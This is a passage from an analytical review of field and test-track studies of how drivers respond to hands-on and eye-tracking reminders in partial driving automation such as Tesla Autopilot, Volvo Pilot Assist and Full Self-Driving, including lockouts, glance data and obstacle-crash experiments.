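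The scroll wheels normally change Autopilot's speed and following distance or operate the display. Autopilot counted moving either one as applying force to the steering wheel. A driver can roll one with just a thumb, which doesn't put them in a position to steer. A driver who uses a knee on the steering wheel may have both hands busy, although this was rare.

None of these responses requires a look at the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, sees the result as ordinary learning, since drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if the car teaches them that this is what paying attention means. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concluded in *EA22002 Close Resume* that Autopilot's controls and warnings had been insufficient in certain circumstances, and Tesla recalled every car that had Autopilot. But Tesla's *Autosteer* page for owners still describes a feature that requires hands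 on the wheel.

### Sixteen lockouts

Mueller and colleagues expected few or no lockouts but found 16 among four drivers. One driver had 12, another had two, and two had one each. None of the other ten drivers let an alert escalate to a lockout.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one in the following weeks. Mueller and colleagues infer that slowdown and lockout deter misuse, both at the time and in the longer term. But lockouts fell because fewer alerts escalated. About a quarter of escalated alerts ended in lockout in each of the first three weeks (9 of 38, 4 of 17 and 2 of 8), so drivers don't seem to have become better at stopping an escalation once it had begun.

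Fear of another lockout could still explain why fewer alerts escalated. Testing this would require comparing drivers who experienced a lockout with those who didn't, or with drivers of a car without lockouts. With four drivers, the first comparison would provide little evidence. The driver with 12 lockouts had 11 of them after experiencing the first, so for that person the deterrent worked slowly, if at all.

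In the alerts that led to lockout, the last two stages lasted 10.0 seconds on average in the first week and 5.7 seconds in the fourth. The fourth-week figure comes from a single event, and the trend across all 16 events is not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

Drivers tried to turn Autopilot back on in five of the 16 trips. In two of the five, the driver tried two seconds after the lockout, and one of those drivers tried again after 150 seconds. In the other three, the driver tried about two to five minutes after the lockout. Mueller and colleagues suggest that drivers either missed or didn't understand the message that Autopilot was unavailable for the rest of the drive. An attempt after two seconds could be habit, because drivers normally restart Autopilot after it ends. An attempt after five minutes is better evidence of misunderstanding, although the driver may just have been checking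 whether the lockout was still in effect.

Coders could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and in eight of those, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first icon appeared. The driver in such a case might have been holding a phone in the other hand and ignoring everything until the car slowed down, or might have believed they were already doing what Autopilot required and not understood why the alarm continued. A designer would use a firmer lockout for the first problem and a better sensor for the second. Glance data would help distinguish these explanations, but coders could seldom see the drivers' eyes in these recordings, and one driver probably accounts for most of the lockouts.

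### What went with escalation

Mueller and colleagues fitted a logistic model of escalation to the 2,485 alerts for which coders could see the driver's hands, eyes and activities. Only 30 of these alerts (1.2%) escalated. The model estimates how the odds of escalation change when a driver spends 10 percentage points more of the time on a given behavior.

| Change | Odds of escalation multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
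|---|---|---|
| One more week in the study | 0.64 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| 10 points more time with two hands on the wheel | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |
| 10 points more time with one hand on the wheel | 0.94 | 0.86 to 1.03 |
| 10 points more time on activities unrelated to driving | 1.09 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| 10 points more time looking at the road | 0.88 | 0.67 to 1.15 |
| 10 points more time looking down or over the shoulder | 1.11 | 0.86 to 1.44 |

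Suppose an alert has a 1.2% chance of escalating. If the driver's share of time on the phone is 50 percentage points higher, the odds are multiplied by 1.09 five times, or by 1.54 in total, and the chance rises to about 1.8%. If the share of time with both hands on the wheel is 50 points higher instead, the chance falls to about 0.5%. These differences are noticeable, but even the driver with the phone silences the great majority of alerts in the first stage.

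The estimates for glances are in the expected direction, but 30 escalated alerts are too few to distinguish them from no effect. Mueller and colleagues measured each behavior over both the 10 seconds before the alert and the alert itself. When an alert escalates, the driver isn't responding for much of that period, so the model's predictors partly describe the failure to respond instead of predicting it.

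Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 67% of escalated alerts, compared with 52% of first-stage ones. Timing offers a simpler explanation for this difference than an effect of touching the wheel. More than half of the escalated alerts occurred in the first week, when drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of most alerts. If escalated alerts had begun with a hand on the wheel as often as all alerts did each week, the overall figure would have been about 64%, close to the actual 67%.

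### How drivers used the windows

The weekly trends match what Mueller and colleagues had predicted for drivers who learn the sequence. First-stage alerts shortened to about three seconds, but they should have lengthened towards 15 if drivers had been exploiting the silent 15 seconds between the icon and the first tone. Drivers were therefore using the time before the icon appears, which starts again after each nudge. This period lasts roughly half a minute at motorway speed if the newer cars resembled those that Bauchwitz and Cummings tested.

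Mueller and colleagues suggest closing these windows by basing the alerts on the driver's behavior during the trip. The car could track how often the driver has needed a reminder, how far the alerts escalated and what the driver did afterwards, and then respond earlier or escalate faster. For a driver who kept nudging the wheel and letting go, the half minute would get shorter. They also suggest earlier and faster alerts for everyone, but with a torque sensor this would bother many drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

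Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by only 9 points, and the share spent looking at the road hardly changed. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from drivers who had stopped holding the wheel but watched the road about as much as before. For these drivers, waiting for the icon is a sensible way to deal with a sensor that can't detect a resting hand, because the first-stage alert is silent and a nudge of the wheel ends it.

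The quick responses are also evidence that drivers weren't usually absorbed in something else. Each alert began with a silent icon on a central display, and drivers ended 98% of alerts before the first tone. Someone reading in their lap would often miss the icon, unless they had learned roughly when to look up. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier research in which people developed this sense of timing after fairly brief exposure to reminders. A driver who had it could read for 25 seconds, look up, nudge the wheel and go back to reading. These recordings can't rule that out, because the coded period starts only 10 seconds before the icon.

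They also cover a small part of the driving. With 10 seconds on either side of each alert, the coded video adds up to about 25 hours. At an average of 60 mph, the drivers used Autopilot for about 200 hours, so nearly nine-tenths of that time is missing. Drivers who learned to nudge the wheel before the icon was due, and so never triggered a reminder, don't appear at all. The missing video around the alerts is a smaller problem, but it is unlikely to be random, because darkness hid the drivers from the camera and people may well use their phones differently at night. Mueller and colleagues got similar patterns when they included the partly coded recordings, but these don't show what drivers did while the camera couldn't see them.

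The effect on safety is even harder to judge, because the study doesn't measure the consequences of long or short lapses of attention. IIHS notes that longer lapses carry a greater risk of a crash, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones might help. But at some point, short lapses become so frequent that the attention between them does little good.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the US National Transportation Safety Board, nevertheless referred to the study at a board meeting on two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, according to Wu (2026), in *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research*. BlueCruise permits hands-free driving and monitors the driver's eyes, so nudging the wheel is not the concern there. Gershon expects drivers to develop a similar habit with cameras, glancing at the road just long enough to avoid an alert.

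Mueller and colleagues also didn't compare these recordings with recordings of the same people driving without Autopilot. People might handle their phones more in the fourth week with any borrowed car, as they get used to it and forget about the cameras. The 9-point increase can't be attributed to Autopilot or its reminders without data on manual driving from the same month. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for drivers of a Volvo in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*.

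## Reminders, hands and glances in other cars and over longer use

Reminders became more frequent with practice in other cars as well as with Autopilot. It is less clear that automation makes drivers more distracted, because in one study drivers used their phones more as the weeks passed even on days when they had to drive without automation. In the newest data, from Teslas with a cabin camera that monitors the driver's eyes, drivers still seem to get a reminder every few minutes.

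### One day a week without automation

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, recorded 30 commuters around Salt Lake City for six to eight weeks. None had used partial automation before, and the researchers encouraged them to use it on the interstate whenever they felt comfortable. Fourteen drove Teslas, nine a Volvo XC90, six a Nissan Rogue and one a Cadillac CT6. Only the Cadillac's reminders depended on where the driver was looking, so the study is almost entirely about hands-on reminders.

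Some drivers rarely or never got a warning. Among those who got any, the rate ranged from 0.03 per minute (about one every half hour) to 1.93 per minute (one every 31 seconds). A driver who moved the wheel only when reminded would get warnings at about the top rate if the car had the 30-second interval that Bauchwitz and Cummings measured in the Model 3. According to Cooper and colleagues, people who got several warnings a minute treated them as a nuisance that they could quiet with gentle pressure on the wheel or a glance at the road.

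Warnings became more frequent over the weeks (p = 0.002). Drivers used the automation for a steady share of their driving, more than 70%, so greater use does not explain the rise. Cooper and colleagues think drivers had begun to monitor the car in a more relaxed way. But they counted mild and severe warnings together, so we can't tell whether the severe ones became rarer, as they did with Autopilot. The later weeks also include fewer drivers, with 30 in the third week and 12 in the eighth.

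The study is most useful for how it handles drivers' choice of when to use the automation. Cooper and colleagues counted the problems on each stretch of road, such as slow traffic, bad weather or roadworks, and found that drivers used the automation less when there were more of them. The systems rarely cut out because of the weather, so this seems to have been mostly the drivers' own choice. The choice is sensible, but it complicates comparisons with manual driving. If people also put their phones down in heavy traffic, phone use will look higher with automation even if the automation has no effect on it.

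The researchers therefore picked one day a week at random when each driver had to drive without automation. They compared it with another day from the same week, with similar weather, when the driver could choose whether to use automation. While labelling what the driver was doing, they covered the automation's indicators on their monitors with painter's tape so that their expectations wouldn't influence the labels.

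An invented example shows why the extra day matters. Suppose a driver handles a phone for 12% of the time on easy stretches and 4% on hard ones, whether or not the automation is on. Easy stretches make up 70% of the commute, and the driver uses the automation on all of them and nowhere else.

| Kind of driving | Stretches it covers | Time on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on | Easy | 12% |
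| Manual by choice | Hard | 4% |
| Day without automation | Both | 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 4% = 9.6% |

Comparing the first two rows would suggest that automation triples phone use, although in this example it does nothing. The actual results look much like this:

| Behavior with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| All secondary tasks together | More common (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.31) |
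| Text messaging | More common (p = 0.03) | No significant difference (p = 0.49) |
| Listening to the radio | More common (p < 0.001) | More common (p = 0.025) |
| Visible signs of fatigue | More common (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.35) |

This challenges the claim that automation causes drivers to take up secondary tasks. Radio listening was the only task more common with automation than in both comparisons, and Cooper and colleagues do not consider it a significant safety concern. The day without automation isn't a perfect match either, because it includes hard stretches where the driver would have switched the automation off. But that should make automation look worse than it is, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared.

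A study of 30 people could still miss a modest increase. This one also measured tasks rather than glances, so it could not show whether drivers sent the same number of messages but looked at each one for longer.

Drivers used their smartphones more with each week of the study, whether or not the automation was on. Texting was unusually rare in the first week, perhaps because drivers were still conscious of the cameras. So the rise in non-driving activities among drivers new to Autopilot might have happened in any borrowed car.

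One result does suggest a change specific to automation. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, tested drivers from the same project on two highways before and after the six to eight weeks of practice. At first, the drivers' responses suggested that they paid more attention to driving with automation than without it. Afterward, their attention with automation had fallen on the simpler highway. Brain recordings showed no such fall, so the evidence is mixed.

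### Three groups in the same two Volvos

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect of automation in *Rinse and repeat*, an earlier version of their paper on three samples of drivers. Each of the 29 drivers borrowed one of two Volvo S90s for four weeks. The cars' Pilot Assist system, like Autopilot, used a torque sensor to detect hands on the wheel. Of the three groups, only B and C are new. Group A is the ten drivers from the team's original 2021 study, whose video the researchers recoded.

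In the table, "distracted" means doing something that takes both eyes and hands, such as handling a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group and fortnight | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted in manual driving | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Both hands off with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| A, second | 1.0 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
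| B, first | 2.4 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 0.1% |
| B, second | 0.6 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| C, first | 18.0 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| C, second | 7.9 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 2.0% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. Group C was about twice as distracted with Pilot Assist from the first fortnight on. Reagan and colleagues also estimated how the odds with Pilot Assist compared with the odds in manual driving, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

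| Group | Distraction, first fortnight | Distraction, second fortnight | Both hands off, first fortnight | Both hands off, second fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 (0.2–1.5) | 1.2 (0.8–1.8) | 3.8 (1.4–10.2) | 17.4 (3.4–87.9) |
| B | 0.7 (0.3–1.7) | 3.3 (2.0–5.5) | Too rare to estimate | Too rare to estimate |
| C | 2.3 (1.1–4.6) | 1.3 (0.7–2.6) | 11.3 (5.5–23.2) | 8.4 (2.6–27.0) |

Only two of the six estimates for distraction clearly differ from 1. The odds of driving hands-free rose much more, but from a very low level. Group A's odds ratio of 17.4 corresponds to driving hands-free 6.2% of the time.

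A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives 17 as the increase in hands-free driving between the start and end of the original trial. IIHS probably mixed up two comparisons, because in the later analysis of the same ten drivers, 17.4 is the difference from manual driving and the increase over time is about 9.6.

The hours of use in the first table may explain why group C was distracted "from the start". In the analysed video, drivers in group C averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first fortnight, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. Drivers in groups A and B averaged less than 20 minutes over the whole month. If people begin to relax after an hour or so of use, most of group C would have passed that point early in the study. The researchers divided the month by date, so the same fortnight covers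 very different amounts of experience. Dividing group C's driving by hours of use would show whether they too began cautiously.

There are other possible reasons. Volvo dealers updated the software between the groups. After the first update, in June 2017, the steering stayed on in more places, such as past exits and through curves. Researchers had told groups A and B mainly about the system's limits, but they emphasised its benefits to group C and demonstrated it before letting them drive. They also changed the recruitment rules, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either other group. Reagan and colleagues say they can't separate these causes without more data.

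The change in group B is based on very little driving. The data for its second fortnight include only 0.6 hours with Pilot Assist, or 36 minutes for the whole group. Eating, grooming and similar tasks took up 24% of that time, or less than nine minutes, and one driver eating a single meal could account for much of it.

Group C is more informative about reminders because its cars had a stronger one. Before July 2018, Pilot Assist showed a text instruction to steer. The second update added a picture of hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and tones that became more urgent. Drivers in group C let go of the wheel for about four seconds at a time on average, compared with 11 seconds in group A's second fortnight. Volvo's representatives consider this consistent with the purpose of the updates.

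The stronger reminder did not prevent distraction. Drivers in group C held a phone for 9.0% of their driving time, compared with 1.9% in group A and 0.8% in group B, although they typed on the phone or otherwise manipulated it for only 0.5% of their driving time. A driver can hold a phone in one hand and the wheel in the other, and a torque sensor will detect only the hand on the wheel.

### Do hands predict eyes?

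The Volvo drivers almost never let go of the wheel, whereas Tesla drivers often did. Yet the Volvo drivers were not very attentive, which suggests that whether a driver's hands are on the wheel is a poor indicator of what else the driver is doing.

Shutko and colleagues provide more direct evidence in an early case study of Autopilot. They recorded 16 Tesla owners, all committed daily users of the system, for three consecutive days and found no relation between what the drivers did with their hands and where they looked. The drivers' off-road glances were somewhat like those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, but varied much more.

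Sixteen people are too few to rule out a weak relation. The answer may also depend on whether we compare different drivers or different moments for the same driver. A driver who habitually lets go of the wheel may watch the road as well as one who doesn't, but both have to take a hand off the wheel to pick up a phone.

Drivers who mostly keep their hands off the wheel would get a hands-on reminder every time the interval ran out, while drivers who mostly hold it would seldom get one, even if both groups looked away equally often. This could explain part of the very wide range of warning rates among the Salt Lake City commuters. If the two groups are equally attentive, the number of hands-on reminders a driver gets is weak evidence of how well that driver supervises the car.

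### Longer glances in other studies

Glance measurements in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention* (Gaspar and Carney, 2019) support the earlier finding that Tesla owners look away for longer with Autopilot on. Gaspar and Carney lent ten people a Tesla Model S for a week of commuting on a busy interstate. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, as was the longest total time they looked away within a cluster of glances.

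Clusters of glances matter because a driver can miss a lot without any one glance being long. Suppose a driver looks at a phone three times for 1.5 seconds, with half a second on the road in between. The driver has looked away for 4.5 of 5.5 seconds, but no single glance exceeds the usual two-second threshold. A camera monitor that resets after each brief look at the road would also fail to detect this. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to make unusually long glances and clusters of glances, which an average would largely hide.

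Using the eye trackers built into Mercedes-Benz test cars, Ebel and colleagues found that the average glance at the touchscreen was 12% longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20% longer when the car also steered. The odds of at least one glance over two seconds were 2.7 and 3.6 times as high, respectively. Much of the increase therefore occurred even when the car controlled only its speed and the driver still had to steer.

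The drivers also used the screen differently with partial automation. The odds that a sequence of touches included the map were 2.3 times as high as in manual driving, and the odds that it included a list were 1.6 times as high. The odds for ordinary buttons did not differ. Maps and lists take more looking, so drivers seem to have saved those tasks for when partial automation was on.

The data from Ebel and colleagues can't quite show that drivers are more likely to engage in touchscreen tasks with automation, as they conclude, because each record begins when a driver touches the screen. The analysis covers what drivers did after starting a task, not how often they started one. The glance results are therefore compatible with those of Cooper and colleagues, since drivers may take on about as many tasks with automation as without it but look away for longer during each one.

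However, the Mercedes drivers chose when to use the automation and had no assigned days without it. The model includes the car's speed and the road's curvature but not traffic, so quiet roads may account for some of the longer glances. Repeating the random control days with an eye tracker would show how much.

### Reminders from a cabin camera

The largest body of data on camera-based reminders comes from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that also handles junctions and changes lanes on its own. Tesla monitors the driver with the cabin camera and the torque sensor, and the car can remind the driver to look at the road or put their hands on the wheel.

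Tesla's *Article 39* is a set of analyses supporting the company's request for exemptions from the UN rules in Europe. One exemption would let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes even if the monitor has just detected inattention. Tesla therefore has an interest in showing that drivers are attentive at those moments. It counted reminders in the seven seconds before 513 million lane changes in North America between 6 October and 5 December 2025:

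| | Highways | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes | 220 million | 293 million |
| Any reminder in the 7 seconds before | 2.16% | 2.81% |
| Reminder to look at the road | 0.57% | 0.62% |

Tesla concludes that distraction is rare, but its percentages cover only seven seconds, and reminders look more frequent when we convert them into rates. If the moments before lane changes are typical of highway driving, a 2.16% chance of a reminder in seven seconds means one every 7 ÷ 0.0216 = 324 seconds, or 5.4 minutes. If each reminder lasts three seconds and Tesla also counted those already under way, the window is effectively ten seconds long and the interval becomes 7.7 minutes. Autopilot newcomers with the torque sensor got a reminder about every three minutes at 60 mph, so drivers of the newer cars seem to get them less often, but not dramatically less.

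By the same calculation, drivers would get a reminder to look at the road every 20 to 30 minutes. In about three-quarters of the lane changes with a reminder, drivers got only a hands-on reminder, which is surprising for a system with a camera. Tesla asks European regulators to let it leave out hands-on requests whenever the camera can monitor the driver, so some of these reminders may have come when the camera couldn't.

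Reminders may be less frequent just before lane changes than during the rest of the drive, because a driver who sees the turn signal come on has a reason to look up. The absence of a reminder also does not prove that the driver was watching the road, since a driver who had learned the monitor's limits could appear attentive while looking elsewhere.

Frequent reminders don't necessarily mean danger either. In the US government study of 120 drivers, Russell, Blanco and colleagues recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, none of them associated with a request to intervene. This is reassuring about the moments when drivers got alerts, but it also means the alerts gave no warning of the near-crashes.

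Trends are hard to interpret because the monitor changes. As with the Volvos, a software change could raise or lower the number of reminders even if drivers behaved the same. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring*, an article on an enthusiast site, reports that a mid-2026 release made the monitor more sensitive and better at tracking drivers with eyewear, after Tesla had apparently relaxed it. The lane-change count also began around the time of a change in major software version.

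Tesla also analysed where drivers looked in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line, across 12,294 manual and 16,013 automated lane changes in its European engineering cars. These glances are a closer measure of supervision than reminders are, as with Super Cruise's automated lane changes.

| Drivers who made at least one relevant check | Manual | Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changes to the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
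| Lane changes to the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla regards this as strong evidence that drivers do not become complacent. But the drivers were engineering staff, whose job is to watch the system, although Tesla says that demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results. Another problem is that looks at the central screen count as relevant checks, along with looks at mirrors and side windows. Drivers using Full Self-Driving have more reason to look at the screen, which shows what the car is about to do, but they may not look for a car in the next lane. Counting only looks at mirrors and windows would make the comparison fairer. Studying ordinary drivers over several days, as *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* did for Super Cruise, would also be better.

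Tesla's results on fatigue conflict with those from Salt Lake City. On North American highways, its monitor recorded 0.44 fatigue events per 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving and 1.34 in manual driving. Cooper and colleagues found no significant difference between automated driving and their days without automation, and more fatigue with automation than in manual driving by choice. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not account for the time of day, which affects fatigue. The measure may also favour automation. Tesla describes its drowsiness warning as responding to "fatigued driving patterns", and if these include weaving within the lane, a car that steers itself will show fewer of them however sleepy the driver is.

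None of these figures comes from tracking individual drivers over time, so they can't show whether people learn to satisfy a camera as the newcomers learned to satisfy Autopilot's torque sensor. The 14-month study by Llaneras and colleagues found that drivers kept responding quickly to reminders, but someone who had learned when to expect the reminders would respond quickly too. Carmakers could examine this with data they can collect remotely. For *Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues gathered data from thousands of cars, mainly to find out how often, when and where customers used Super Cruise. If researchers had each owner's eyes-on-road reminders by month and software version, and how long the owner looked at the road after each one, they could see whether those looks get shorter over time, approaching the minimum the camera accepts.

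## Track and road experiments on reminders and readiness to act

Recordings of ordinary driving show where drivers look and what their hands do, but they seldom show how drivers respond when the car misses something, because such failures are rare. Drivers also decide for themselves when to hold the wheel and when to look away. In an experiment, researchers can assign a hands-on rule to some drivers and not others, let the automation run for a while and then put an obstacle in the lane. In two experiments by Volvo, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle, including some who were watching the road, so eyes on the road are not reliable evidence that a driver is supervising the car.

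### Half an hour behind a lead car

In 2018, Volvo researchers published three test-track experiments with 106 company employees, none of whom developed automation. Each spent 30 minutes in an XC90 that steered and kept its distance almost flawlessly, following a lead car at up to 70 km/h with no other traffic. The lead car then swerved and revealed either an inflatable dummy car or a filled rubbish bag.

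The 30 drivers in the first experiment got no reminders. The researchers told them that the car could drive itself the whole way, but that they should supervise it and keep their hands off the wheel. Eleven looked away from the path ahead for more than eight seconds at a time, one of them for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Looking anywhere but straight ahead through the windscreen counted as looking away, and so did closed eyes. The car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody crashed.

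In the second experiment, 16 drivers got attention reminders. A person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered a reminder after a single off-path glance of more than 3.4 seconds, or after 12 seconds of mostly looking away. This was stricter than the UN rules, which allow five seconds. A human observer should also make fewer mistakes than a camera in a production car. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the median share of off-path glances longer than two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%.

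The share of time drivers spent looking at the path ahead rose much less, from 78.8% to 81.6%, because they looked away 664 times an hour instead of 566. Dividing the time off-path by the number of glances gives an average of about 1.0 second with reminders and 1.3 seconds without, so drivers mostly swapped long glances for more short ones. That is safer, but we would expect it both from drivers who were supervising and from drivers who only wanted to avoid the message. The group with reminders had also read a manual that stressed their responsibility, so the reminders may not explain all of the change.

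The third experiment added training. Sixty drivers learned, usually in a half-hour class some days beforehand, that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. All got reminders to look ahead. Half also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and they got a message after five seconds hands-free and a sound after ten.

In the last two experiments, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor warned the driver.

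| Instructions | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes | Bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Class | Eyes | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes | Dummy car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Class | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| **All** | | | **76** | **21 (28%)** |

The reminders worked as intended. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the obstacle, the 76 drivers who received them looked at the path ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for drivers without reminders. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed the video of the same drivers again and found that all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds.

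### Seeing the obstacle and waiting

Pipkorn and colleagues timed each driver's first visible sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel and first steering movement. Combining their figures gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the obstacle | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | The obstacle comes into view beyond a crest |
| 8 | The lead car hides it again |
| About 7.5 | Median driver shows surprise |
| 3.5 | The lead car starts to swerve |
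| 2.5 | The obstacle is fully visible |
| 1.9 | Median first steering by drivers with low trust in the car |
| 1.1 | Median first steering by drivers with high trust in the car |

The typical driver visibly reacted about four seconds before the lead car moved, then waited. Of the 21 drivers who crashed, about a third never touched the wheel and nearly half never steered.

The Volvo researchers think these drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. In interviews afterwards, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected this, although the researchers had told them otherwise. One had been about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag. Most drivers who avoided the obstacle doubted the car would deal with it. The researchers used a seven-point scale to group drivers by their trust in the car to handle the situation. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the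 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

The trust ratings are weaker evidence because drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a dummy car has a reason to say they trusted the system rather than admit they were slow. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing only as an association.

Better support comes from a later experiment with the same swerving lead car, described in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022). Some drivers used adaptive cruise control for 30 minutes and so had to steer for themselves. Others used a simulated system that took full responsibility for driving but asked them to take over 9 or 18 seconds before the obstacle. Nobody crashed, so the obstacle was avoidable even by people who had been free to do something else until the request. Both groups had an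 unmistakable sign that steering was their job, which the supervising drivers lacked.

Expectation may not explain every crash. Ten of the 21 drivers said they hadn't noticed the obstacle before the lead car swerved, although they had been looking at it when it first came into view. Their failure may have been one of attention, in that they looked at the obstacle without taking it in. The Volvo researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it more likely that drivers saw the obstacle and predicted wrongly. Early signs of surprise support that view for most drivers, though Pipkorn and colleagues define surprise broadly enough to include a shift in posture or a fixed gaze. Both kinds of driver would appear attentive to a camera-based monitor.

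Pipkorn and colleagues, however, cite a further analysis of these drives that linked three patterns in the preceding half hour to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the path ahead too little, keeping the gaze unusually concentrated on it, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, and 70% of the drivers who crashed showed it. Its value for prediction depends on how many of the other drivers showed it too. But the finding suggests that a monitor could assess risk better from half an hour of glances than from whether the driver is looking ahead at the moment. A driver who stares fixedly ahead, as in the second pattern, would get no reminders at all, which is a problem for designers.

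### When the rules require a hand on the wheel

In the third experiment, the researchers assigned the hands-on rule to some drivers, so they could test whether it made them readier to act, which is unclear from the Super Cruise takeover times. Drivers with the rule first steered slightly later, a median of 1.31 seconds before the obstacle compared with 1.58 seconds for those without it, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.53). Nine of the 30 drivers with the rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. At least seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

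The groups are too small to show that the rule makes no difference to crashes. By the usual approximation, the results are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 16 percentage points lower under the rule to 29 points higher. But they do show that a driver with eyes ahead and a hand on the wheel can't be relied on to intervene.

The experiments also suggest that a hand on the wheel is weaker evidence of readiness when a rule requires it. In the second experiment, where drivers could put their hands where they liked, all 11 who avoided the bag took hold of the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who crashed touched it in the last 15. This is partly true by definition, since drivers must touch the wheel to steer round the bag, but the timing is still informative. Among drivers who started hands-free, those with low trust in the car took hold a median of 2.4 seconds before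 the obstacle, compared with 1.2 seconds for those with high trust. Reaching for the wheel showed that a driver had decided to get ready, which could not be inferred from a hand that was there all along because of a reminder.

Hands-on reminders did help in one earlier experiment. *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving* (Llaneras, Cannon and Green, 2017) reports a test of 25 drivers in a prototype that imitated partial automation. Green had represented General Motors in earlier government research, and the alerts were candidates for a production car. Drivers complied with the alerts substantially more when ignoring them had consequences. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, one consequence was having to hold the wheel, and drivers then intervened more successfully when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

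This may not contradict the Volvo result, because the two hands-on rules worked differently. Volvo's applied all the time, however attentive the driver was, while the prototype's applied to drivers who had ignored a reminder to look at the road, so grabbing the wheel interrupted a lapse in attention. The failures also differed. A driver holding the wheel can feel a drift and may correct it by reflex, but can't feel an obstacle straight ahead.

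Pipkorn suggests combining the two approaches. A driver who seemed not engaged enough would first have to rest their hands on the wheel, then resist a steering force from the car, and finally do some of the steering. The later steps would be harder to do absent-mindedly than a nudge. They would also make the car behave more like one with only adaptive cruise control, and no driver using only that system crashed.

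A hands-on rule might still keep drivers from picking up a phone, but the Volvo experiments could not test this. The German project on hands-free driving gives the idea only limited support. According to VDA, drivers using hands-free Level 2 systems looked at the road at least as much as drivers using hands-on ones. The hands-free systems also tracked the driver's gaze, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having hands on the wheel.

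### Where eyes matter more than hands

Looking at the road still matters, because a driver who looks away can't respond to a hazard that can only be seen. In the third Volvo experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash.

*Effects of Distraction in On-Road Level 2 Automated Driving* (2021) compares the effects of having eyes off the road and hands off the wheel. The 36 participants drove a Tesla Model S on a test track, despite the paper's title, with and without Autopilot, while sorting emails, choosing music or adjusting the temperature. When they heard an unexpected warning, they had to change lanes quickly, as if to avoid a hazard. Having their eyes off the road before the warning could delay the lane change more than having their hands off the wheel. That makes sense, because a hand can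 reach the wheel while the driver is still working out where the other lane is.

During the more demanding tasks, some glances away from the road lasted over 30 seconds. The researchers had assigned the tasks, so these glances show how long drivers can look away with Autopilot on, not how often they choose to. Participants also avoided the problem that the Volvo drivers faced, because the warning told them that they had to act and what to do. The experiment therefore measures how fast drivers respond once they know they have to act.

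Drivers using partial automation can look at a hazard as early as manual drivers and still act later. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent simulator experiment, measured looking and acting separately. Automation made a significant difference to how soon drivers first looked at a hazard in only one event, in which a pedestrian approached the road but never stepped out, and the researchers suspect that this result was due to chance. In the three events where the hazard materialised, drivers using hands-free partial automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than manual drivers and came closer to a collision. Most of the manual drivers acted proactively.

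### Steering errors in real traffic

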